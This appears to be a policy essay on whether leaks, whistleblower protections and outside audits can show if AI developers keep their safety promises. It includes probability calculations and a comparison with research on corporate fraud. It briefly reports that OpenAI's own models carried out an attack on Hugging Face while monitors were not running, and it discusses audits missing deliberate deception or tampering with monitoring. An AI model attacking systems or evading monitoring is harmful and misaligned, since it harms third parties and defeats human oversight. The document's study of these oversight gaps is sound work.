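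As METR's technical contact, Korbak would have been an obvious suspect if METR had received something it should not have. The letter says he had also worked on why the reasoning of models like GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, a question few people outside OpenAI could investigate.

Some people at OpenAI kept talking to reporters after the dismissals. In November, five people described the company's security problems to Reuters, and more than two dozen people talked to Axios about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Those sources mostly passed on complaints and opinions that many colleagues shared, and neither story included the results of a specific safety test. This would fit with fear of identification deterring leaks of detailed evidence more than leaks of general concern, but it is weak evidence because safety test results rarely leaked before October either.

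### The demand for a "right to warn"

Current and former AI employees asked for protection against this kind of consequence in their June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

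The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, set out four principles for companies. They should end non-disparagement terms, support a culture of open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks with the public after other channels had failed.

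OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The three researchers addressed their letter to that committee in 2026, after losing their jobs.

The request for an independent organisation is the most relevant to the 2026 dispute. METR has the expertise the signatories had in mind, and OpenAI had brought it in, but OpenAI and its staff disagreed about what employees could tell it. Such a channel protects employees only if the company states in advance which information they may pass on.

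Legislators took up part of the demand. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. California adopted SB 53 three months later.

### What the law protects in December 2026

Three questions decide whether a law helps an employee: who it covers, which subjects it covers and who may receive the report.

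| Law | Who has protection | Subject of the report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
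| California's general whistleblower law | Employees of any kind | A violation of law | Government and law enforcement agencies, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A violation of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | Employees; a version proposed for the defence bill adds contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Government bodies or the company |

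SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who finds a problem outside their own job may not either. The law also sets a high threshold for danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

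The protection for reports of violations matters more for safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an employee can report a breach with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely. An engineer whom SB 53 does not cover could report the same breach under California's general law, because it would violate a state statute.

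Vague commitments weaken this protection. An employee who worried in June 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests would have found it hard to argue that the tests threatened 50 lives. Whether the missing monitors violated the framework depended on whether the tests counted as a "deployment", which is still in dispute. The employee would have needed to form a reasonable view on that question before knowing whether the law protected them.

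SB 53 would probably have given Korbak and Balesni little protection, even though it was written for safety staff. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so the law does not protect what employees tell METR. The researchers could have a claim if they reported a covered danger or violation to their managers and OpenAI dismissed them for it. They have not publicly described such a report.

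European law is broader. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act, and people can report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A whistleblower may also go public if the authorities fail to act within a set period, normally three months, or if the public interest is in imminent danger. It is the only one of the four laws in the table that might protect talking to a reporter. But the directive works through the national laws of EU members, so an OpenAI employee in San Francisco probably cannot rely on it. It also covers only violations, and the AI Act may not apply to a research model that a company never releases.

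The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Existing protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and mostly don't cover warnings about AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. No federal protection specific to AI employees had become law by early December.

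Congress could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived would depend on the final wording and on what protections Congress put in their place.

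### Why a protected report may stay secret

These laws mostly protect reports to officials, who have good reasons to keep those reports confidential. Publication could identify the employee, warn the company about an investigation or help an attacker exploit a weakness. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, containing only anonymous, aggregated information. The public might learn that several employees had reported violations, but not which company was involved or what it had done.

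A report can still have a large effect in private. The attorney general could investigate, demand documents and fine the developer, and a lawsuit might eventually make some of the evidence public. If the state found no violation or settled quietly, outsiders might never know anyone had complained.

The public knows about the 2024 SEC complaint about OpenAI's agreements because the whistleblowers' letter reached the press. The outcome of the complaint is still unknown.

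## What leaks reach, what they miss, and why

Leaks about AI developers have given reporters documents on staff terms, chatbot rules and contracts. On security, testing and internal use, reporters have mostly had to rely on what insiders told them, and they have rarely learned how well a safeguard worked. A story of 4 December 2026 is a partial exception.

The Financial Times reported that day that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. The scale measures how well a developer can protect its model weights from digital or physical theft. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal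 gangs, but it needs level 4 or 5 to stop state-backed attackers reliably.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. If so, the sources passed on an outsider's estimate, not a test of the controls. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave the same rating under her own name. Anthropic had also conceded much of the point in August, when it described state-backed attackers with novel techniques as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, so failing to stop them would not break a promise. A rating just below level 3 could be more serious, because it might mean that even criminals could get in, but the rating alone does not show which requirements a company missed.

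### The cases side by side

The table compares this story with thirteen other leaks. The last row is the India test, which became public through named testimony. A leak can show a rule, an act or the state of a safeguard, meaning how well it worked. The delay runs from the start of the conduct to publication.

| Case | Kind of commitment | Form | What it showed | Confirmed or disputed | Delay | Specific public promise shown broken? |
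|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers | Staff terms | Document | Rule and acts | Confirmed | About five years | No |
| Meta's chatbot standards | What models may say | Document | Rule | Confirmed | Unknown | No |
| Profit test for AGI | Contracts | Document | Rule | Partly confirmed in court | Up to two years | No |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Resources | Source account | Act | Shortage confirmed, size unknown | Up to ten months | Likely, not proved |
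| One week to test GPT-4o | Evaluations | Source account | Act | Length confirmed, effect disputed | Two months | No |
| Days to test o3 | Evaluations | Source account | Act | Effect disputed | Still under way | Possibly, on fine-tuning |
| 2023 intrusion at OpenAI | Security | Source account | State, of a messaging system | Two sources agree | Over a year | No |
| Wide access to OpenAI's code | Security | Source account | State, of access to code | Partly confirmed | About four years | No |
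| Unauthorised use of Mythos | Security | Source account, documents and demonstration | State, of access to a model | Anthropic was investigating | Weeks | No |
| RAND security levels | Security | Source account | State, of protection for weights | Disputed by Anthropic | Unknown | No |
| Late detection of the Hugging Face attack | Internal deployment | Source account | State, of monitoring | Supported by OpenAI's timeline | Two weeks | No |
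| Emails about monitoring | Internal deployment | Document | Act | Lack of monitoring confirmed | Months | No |
| Tens of thousands of incidents | Internal deployment | Source account | Models' behaviour | Not disputed | Unknown | No |
| Fears about unreleased models | Internal deployment | Source account | Staff opinion | Concerns partly acknowledged | Still under way | No |
| India test | Internal approval of tests | Named testimony | Act | Confirmed after a denial | About a year or more | No, but Microsoft skipped a required review |

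None of the fourteen leaks proved that a developer had broken a specific public promise. The accounts of the 20% pledge came closest, but OpenAI had worded the pledge loosely enough that it could argue it hadn't broken it.

Reporters obtained documents in all three cases about staff terms, chatbot rules and contracts. In the other eleven cases, they saw internal correspondence only once, in the emails about monitoring, although the Mythos users also supplied documents and screenshots. Three cases is a small sample, and reporters do not always learn about contracts from documents. For example, the further details of the AGI clause in June 2025 came from a source's account.

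Five of the fourteen leaks revealed something about the state of a safeguard. Of these, only the RAND ratings concerned the protection of model weights, and only the Mythos users could demonstrate the failure they described. None of the fourteen included access logs, a technical test of a safeguard, or a developer's results from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

### How many people hold the material

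The more people hold a secret, the more likely it seems that one of them will talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely on this when they propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways for governments to check each other's compliance. By their count, developers credited 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers defined contributors differently, so the numbers are not comparable, but all three are large. The researchers also note that a violator could involve only a small group of carefully vetted people.

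The three main document leaks fit this explanation. Hundreds of people may have held OpenAI's exit papers, Meta's staff and contractors worked from the chatbot standards, and OpenAI had sent investors the documents on its deal with Microsoft.

OpenAI's shared code store does not fit well with the idea that a problem is more likely to leak when many people have access to the relevant material. Any engineer who used the store could see how much it revealed, yet staff complaints took about four years to reach the public in this detail, and no document came with them. One likely reason is that the code itself would not have proved that too many people could read it. A leaker could have copied thousands of files without showing who else had access, and leaking them would have caused the harm the complaints warned about. Wide access therefore makes exposure more likely only if the material is itself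 evidence of the problem.

The emails about monitoring are an exception in the other direction. A newspaper saw them even though only two employees, some senior executives and perhaps a few others had them. The employees already had copies of their own warnings, so they did not need access to a restricted system.

The number of possible witnesses may also shrink as AI systems do more of the work. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and expects AI systems to take over a substantial share of their research. Baker and colleagues warn that this would weaken every verification method that depends on staff, although managers and people who oversee the systems might remain.

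### What readers can follow and reporters can check

A lay reader can understand a threat to take back someone's pay, or a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a child. The AGI clause is harder, but $100 billion in profits is easy to grasp. Even when leaks concerned technical subjects, most of the published details needed no training to follow, such as a week of tests, a small share of computing power or a rating of 3 out of 5. This suggests that how easy information is to understand affects both which subjects become public and which details about them do.

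However, technical stories can also be published, as The Information's story about the technique behind GPT-6 Astra was. Few general readers could judge how a model's design affects the monitoring of its reasoning, but The Information writes for people who follow the technology industry closely. Getting difficult material published may depend more on finding a specialist publication than on having a simple message.

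A leak is stronger evidence when reporters can authenticate it. OpenAI's exit papers carried executives' signatures, and Vox had hundreds of leaked documents to compare, according to Gizmodo. When Reuters asked, Meta confirmed that its leaked standards were authentic. But a reporter who receives a safety score for an unreleased model cannot rerun the test, because only the developer and its chosen partners have the model.

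Reporters who lack a document can still publish by finding more sources. Three people described the tests of GPT-4o, eight described shorter testing in 2025, and more than two dozen spoke to Axios in November 2026. Having many sources makes it less likely that a story rests on one person's mistake or lie. But a worry shared by twenty people is still no substitute for a measurement, especially if they heard about the problem from the same colleague.

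The three main document leaks cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because in each case many people held the material, readers could follow it, and reporters could check it. The emails about monitoring were also easy to read and check, but probably had few holders. This suggests, weakly, that the number of holders matters less than the other two conditions, since it is only one case.

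### Grievances and legal risk

People who leak often have a complaint of their own. Former OpenAI staff stood to lose equity, and the company had refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. The employees who wrote about monitoring had warned executives and, by their own account, seen nothing change.

Grievance is a weaker explanation for the other cases. Nobody has said publicly who gave Reuters the Meta standards or why. The people who talked about the AGI clause in 2025 may have wanted an advantage in a negotiation. Security engineers whose warnings are ignored also have a grievance, so grievance cannot explain the lack of leaked documents about security.

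Legal risk better explains why leaks rarely include technical details. Someone who leaks a test method or a security design may be disclosing a trade secret, while someone who complains that the tests felt rushed discloses much less.

According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition expressing concern about the speed of AI development. Yet no leak included the test results that might have supported that concern. A shortage of worried staff can't explain this, so either few of them had the evidence or those who had it thought passing it on was too risky.

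The October 2026 dismissals may have increased the risk. Forlini reported that Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers, warned remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why". Sources still continued to give accounts in November.

### Public incidents and the stories of 2026

Seven of the eight leaks about security and internal deployment came out in 2026. Five of those seven followed the Hugging Face attack or the discovery of a recorder in an OpenAI conference room. AsiaOne reports that some former employees were not surprised by the recorder. The complaints they described were years old but became news because of the discovery.

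An incident helps leaks reach the public because editors want more stories on the subject and readers already know the background. Insiders learn that their private worry was justified, and they can discuss the event without revealing its existence, since the company has already admitted it.

Visible incidents make leaks more frequent, but some leaks appeared without one. No public break-in prompted the story of the 2023 intrusion, and Kokotajlo described the India test before anyone outside knew that Microsoft had skipped a review. The report on Mythos was the first news of the unauthorised access. The Financial Times published the RAND ratings two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects much of the world's data. That warning made the theft of AI secrets topical, but it did not reveal a theft.

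Leaks reached these two subjects more often in 2026, but the kind of evidence they supplied changed much less. Before that year, a search would have found almost no leaks about internal deployment. By December there were several, but the emails were the only internal correspondence among the eight, and readers still had no test logs or decisions by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

Source accounts can still have political effects. The day after Axios reported that staff feared their companies' unreleased models, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quoted four US senators who demanded action. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. Reactions like these give reporters a reason to keep covering a subject after the original incident.

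### Are breaches simply rarer where leaks are rare?

All of these explanations assume there was something to leak. But developers might keep their promises about testing and security better than outsiders suspect, leaving insiders with few breaches to reveal. Leaks cannot settle this, because outsiders see the same thing whether a developer kept a promise or broke it and kept that secret.

Evidence that does not depend on an insider deciding to talk is needed to tell whether leaks about security and testing promises are rare because developers keep those promises or because leaks miss the breaches. Auditors could check the same commitments at several developers, choosing the models and dates at random and reading the logs themselves. If they found few breaches, the low number of leaks would probably reflect good conduct. If they found many, leaks must have been missing them. The organisations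 that OpenAI invited in November 2026 to assess its models from inside could supply some of this evidence, but only for one company.

For now, other sources partly make up for what leaks miss. Courts have produced results that no leak contained, such as the failure rates from Meta's chatbot tests. According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, the engineer accused of planting the recorder had used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If true, this is a concrete example of the wide access that insiders had described only in general terms. Victims have been an even more important source on internal deployment, because Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire revealed that OpenAI's staff had widely used a model before outside tests finished.

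Outside security researchers can also find weaknesses without an insider's help. In September 2026, the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code in a security test, as International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported. The test supports the staff's complaints about security but does not show that anyone could have reached the weights.

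These routes also have gaps. A court sees only what is relevant to the lawsuit, a victim sees only what reaches its own systems, and a company chooses its answers to a questionnaire. Still, they suggest that a fair amount was going wrong with internal deployment before leaks about it appeared. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed warning signs in May 2026, about two months before the first of those leaks. People still dispute whether such failures breached OpenAI's safety framework, so they are better evidence of hidden problems than of hidden breaches.

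It is still unclear how well developers protect their model weights. No court, victim or auditor has published a measurement of this, and Anthropic's admission concerns attackers it had never claimed to stop. Evaluations are only slightly better documented.

The rival explanation is probably right that proven breaches will be rare however a company behaves, because vague promises are very hard to break. Some breaches may also not have come to light yet. The exit terms stayed secret for about five years, and developers made many of their promises about testing and internal deployment less than three years ago.

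### Why most of the cases concern OpenAI

OpenAI appears in twelve of the fourteen leaks, Anthropic in four and Meta in one. None of the leaks is about safety at Google DeepMind, xAI or a Chinese developer. Conduct is not the only reason for the difference, so these counts don't show that OpenAI is by far the worst company in the industry.

OpenAI employed many people who were likely to care whether it kept its promises. Fortune (2024) reported that its earlier staff came from AI research or safety communities and had joined a noncommercial laboratory, while many newer recruits came from product, sales and marketing. As the company changed, a group of insiders who knew what it had once promised became disappointed. A developer that never hired such people, or never made such promises, would produce fewer leaks about broken commitments even if it took greater risks.

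Attention to a company also leads to more attention. In June 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", which used legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safety (Nolan, 2025). A collection like this gives reporters background for the next story and shows potential sources that others have already spoken. It also makes cases about OpenAI easier to find than cases about its competitors.

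The lack of leaks from xAI or Chinese developers is therefore poor evidence that they behave better. They may have fewer safety staff who talk to reporters, or their promises may be too few and vague for a leak to contradict. For Chinese companies, the language barrier and weaker press protections probably also reduce what reaches English-language outlets. Good conduct is another possible explanation, and leaks alone can't show which is correct.

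The fourteen leaks were also not drawn at random or from a complete register. The selection favours English-language stories that drew wide coverage and touched on a known commitment. The table omits OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Meta's tests of competitors' chatbots because they bore less directly on a promise, although both stories rested on documents. The totals also depend on how the cases are divided, since the Hugging Face attack and its aftermath account for several rows. The contrast between documents and source accounts is clear enough that it would hold if a few cases on the list changed, but the exact proportions are not estimates for the industry.

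## What leaks and their absence say about compliance

The absence of leaks about a promise is reassuring only if a breach would probably have leaked. A short calculation shows why this absence is fairly good evidence of compliance on exit contracts but very poor evidence of compliance on the security of model weights.

### How much silence is worth

The calculation uses two numbers. The first, p, is the chance that a developer has broken a particular commitment, estimated before looking for leaks. The second, q, is the exposure probability, the chance that a leak makes a broken commitment of that kind public. We assume for now that leaks are never false.

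Silence can then arise in two ways. Either the developer kept the commitment, which has probability 1 − p, or it broke the commitment and nothing leaked, which has probability p(1 − q). Together these add up to 1 − pq. The chance of a breach after silence is the second probability as a share of that total:

P(breach, given silence) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Imagine 1,000 commitments, of which developers have broken 300, so p is 0.3. If q, the share of breaches that leaks expose, is 0.6, then leaks expose 180 breaches and 120 stay hidden. Developers have therefore broken 120 of the 820 commitments with no leak, or about 15%, so the absence of a leak halves the estimated chance of a breach. If q is only 0.05, leaks expose 15 breaches and 285 stay hidden. Developers have then broken 285 of the 985 commitments with no leak, or about 29%, so the absence of a leak barely changes the original estimate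 of 30%.

These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured q for any kind of AI commitment. The pattern of past leaks suggests that q is higher for staff terms, chatbot rules and contracts than for security, testing and internal deployment, but doesn't show how much higher.

When q is low, the absence of leaks also cannot settle a disagreement about compliance. Suppose a developer's supporter puts the chance of a breach at 10% and a critic puts it at 70%. If q is 0.05, years without a leak would lower their estimates only to just under 10% and 69%.

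The chance that a breach has leaked grows with time. If a breach has a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it has leaked within five years is about 23%, and five years without a leak would lower a 30% estimate that the breach exists to 25%. The absence of leaks is most informative about promises that stay the same, such as a contract clause. A developer replaces its models and security controls so often that five years without a leak is little evidence of whether the current controls work.

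### Why counts of leaks mislead

Dividing the number of exposed breaches by q gives a rough estimate of the total number. Six exposures at a q of 0.6 give an estimate of ten breaches, while one exposure of another kind of breach at a q of 0.05 gives an estimate of twenty. By this estimate, developers broke the second kind of promise twice as often as the first, though comparing the raw counts would lead to the opposite conclusion.

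An estimate based on one leak is very uncertain. If developers broke twenty promises and each breach had an independent 5% chance of leaking, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no leaks. With ten breaches and a 60% chance each, that would fall to about 1 in 10,000. The absence of leaks is therefore strong evidence of compliance on subjects where breaches usually leak, but weak evidence where they rarely do.

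The same problem affects comparisons between companies, because q and the number of precise promises vary by company. It also affects comparisons over time, since the rise in leaks about internal deployment in 2026 may partly reflect a higher q after the attack on Hugging Face.

### False and misleading leaks

A leak can also suggest a breach that never happened. The source may be lying or mistaken, or the document may be genuine but misleading, like a bad test score for a version of a model that the public never received. Let f be the chance that such a leak appears about a commitment the developer has kept. Then:

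P(breach, given a leak) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)

Suppose f is 0.02. Among the 700 commitments that developers kept, 14 will attract a misleading leak. If q is 0.6, there are also 180 leaks about real breaches, so a leak points to a real breach about 93% of the time. If q is 0.05, there are only 15 leaks about real breaches, and the figure drops to 52%.

So a leak about security may deserve more caution than one about staff terms, even if false security leaks are no more common, because true ones are so much rarer. Corroboration also matters more for security leaks. A reporter who has watched unauthorised users operate a restricted model can be far more confident than one who has heard from a single insider that access controls are poor, because the demonstration has a much lower f in the formula.

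False leaks hardly change the value of silence as evidence of compliance. With q = 0.05 and f = 0.02, the chance of a breach after silence is still about 29%.

### From one breach to another

One exposed breach can be evidence of others, because the same executives set priorities across a company. The calculation so far has left this out by treating each promise separately. Suppose half of all developers are careless and break 50% of their promises on every subject, while the other half are careful and break 10%. Before any leak, the chance that a developer has broken a given security promise is 30%. If a leak then proves that the developer broke a promise about staff terms, the chance that it is careless rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that it has broken the security promise rises to 43%.

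That example assumes that careless developers are equally careless about everything. Security may depend more on a separate team with its own budget and managers. If developers who are careless about staff terms break 35% of their security promises and careful ones break 25%, the same leak raises the chance that a developer has broken a security promise only from 30% to 33%.

OpenAI's exit papers are probably closer to the weaker case. They did not clearly break an earlier safety commitment, and the lawyers and personnel managers who usually handle such papers don't guard model weights. But the papers contradicted what senior executives had said about the company's terms. This is a good reason to discount those executives' unsupported assurances, including those about security, and a much weaker reason to think that the controls on the weights had failed.

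The exit papers also discouraged former staff from talking, so q was lower for every other subject than outsiders had assumed. If an outsider took q to be 0.6 when the agreements had reduced it to 0.3, silence should have left their estimate at 23% instead of 15%. After a leak about secrecy terms, people should reconsider what they inferred from earlier silence, as well as how they judge future promises.

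When two promises are linked, silence about one can sometimes help in judging the other. In the example with the strong link, silence about staff terms, at a q of 0.6, lowers the chance of a security breach from 30% to 27%. Silence about security itself, at a q of 0.05, lowers it only to 29%. That first reduction is still small, and it disappears if a company can be careful about contracts and negligent about security.

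### How economists estimated hidden fraud

To estimate q, researchers need information about breaches that stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) found a way to get it for large American companies by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also looked for similar frauds. For this one group of companies, an existing fraud was suddenly more likely to be exposed.

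The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Fear of the new scrutiny could not have prevented this misconduct, because it predated the scandal.

They assume that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then the exposure rate at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, only a third of fraud would normally come to light.

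The economists' best estimate of the actual detection rate was also about a third (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45). It combines the rates for frauds that auditors helped reveal (0.29) and for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors (0.34). Two broader measures gave higher rates, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action. Lawsuits and other cases exposed securities fraud at about 3.4% of large companies in an average year. Dividing that by 0.33 gives the economists' estimate that about 10% were committing it, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

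The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies is surprising but well supported. They were no more likely to be committing fraud on any of eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The economists repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. If Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest, the gap should have lasted.

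The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate is below a third and the amount of fraud is higher than estimated. The definition of fraud calls for more caution, because the lawsuits ended in settlements, so nobody proved intent in court, and the narrowest measure rests on only 21 cases.

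AI developers have had no equivalent event. There are also far too few developers, since the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and the economists needed more than 2,700. Scrutiny would also have to increase at some developers for reasons unrelated to their conduct. OpenAI came under much closer scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, but its own models had carried out the attack. If investigators then found more breaches at OpenAI than at its rivals, they could not tell whether OpenAI had broken more promises or had only been examined more closely.

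The evidence would also be worse. A new auditor can check old accounts, but a developer may have no record of who could copy a model's weights on a given day in 2024. Accounting rules let auditors apply roughly the same standard to thousands of companies, while developers' promises differ and are often vague.

It would be wrong to use the one-third detection rate for fraud as q for AI commitments, because that rate counts fraud exposed by any route, including audits, regulators and lawsuits, while q covers only leaks. Still, if two-thirds of fraud goes undetected despite compulsory audits and lawyers looking for companies to sue, leaks alone are unlikely to expose most breaches of security promises.

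Audits of randomly chosen commitments could eventually provide a direct estimate of q, the probability that a breach leaks. If auditors found ten breaches of one kind of commitment and only one had already leaked, the estimate of q for that kind would be about 0.1.

### Audits with access

An audit is not necessarily likely to find a breach. US public companies had outside auditors when most of their fraud went undetected. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied known cases from 1996 to 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, the SEC and auditors. People with access to information, or a financial reward for reporting, were significantly more likely to expose fraud.

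*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much access an auditor has and how far the auditor has to trust the company. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could find | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of tests on one system, and the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
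| 2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, records of computing power and staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years of full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
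| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, software and staff by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the second level, an auditor could examine most of the promises that leaks have not settled. For example, usage records might show how much computing power OpenAI had given to superintelligence alignment research. The auditor could also rerun some of a developer's safety tests and check whether managers had followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, a few assessments had reached the first level, and the fourth was not yet feasible.

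They also warn that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still be wrong about the company. A developer may protect its public product well while staff use a more dangerous internal model with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about timing. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

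The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They should also have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. But the pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit too narrow to find much.

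OpenAI's arrangement with four outside organisations shows how much scope matters. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

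Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. He called the investigations valuable and thought they plausibly satisfied the White House accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge.

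In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect such behaviour.

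If Meinke is right, a report with no bad findings would, like an absence of leaks, be weak evidence of compliance elsewhere in the company, since the audit would probably have missed a breach there. Readers can at least judge this for themselves, because OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might be unable to tell a narrow audit from a thorough one.

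### Legal reports, incident reports and interviews

Audits are expensive and still rare, so an assessor also has to use weaker checks. These checks cover different promises, and the public often doesn't see their results.

| Check | Hidden commitments it can reach | Main gap | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with access | Testing, security, internal deployment and computing power for safety | Anything outside the agreed scope | Often a summary or redacted report |
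| Reports required by law | Risk assessments, including those for internal deployment | What the developer overlooks or leaves out | The published framework, but not the confidential summaries |
| Incident reports | Failures of safeguards, including in internal deployment | Breaches that cause no reportable incident | Little, unless the government or the developer publishes more |
| Protected interviews | Skipped reviews, ignored warnings and refused resources | Facts that staff never measured | Only what the interviewer publishes |
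| Government review before release | Dangerous abilities of unreleased models | Models that a developer does not submit | Neither the rules nor, as a rule, the results |

Legal duties make a false report riskier for the developer, but the developer still writes the report. Because of these duties, it also matters which document is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself, not the better-known Preparedness Framework, as the framework the company maintains under California's SB 53. A leak showing that OpenAI breached one framework would not automatically show that it breached the other.

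Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to improve its ability to evaluate and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers can also report only the incidents they notice. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to report incidents would have done little until the company discovered the attack. An incident also doesn't always mean that a developer broke a promise, since good safeguards sometimes fail.

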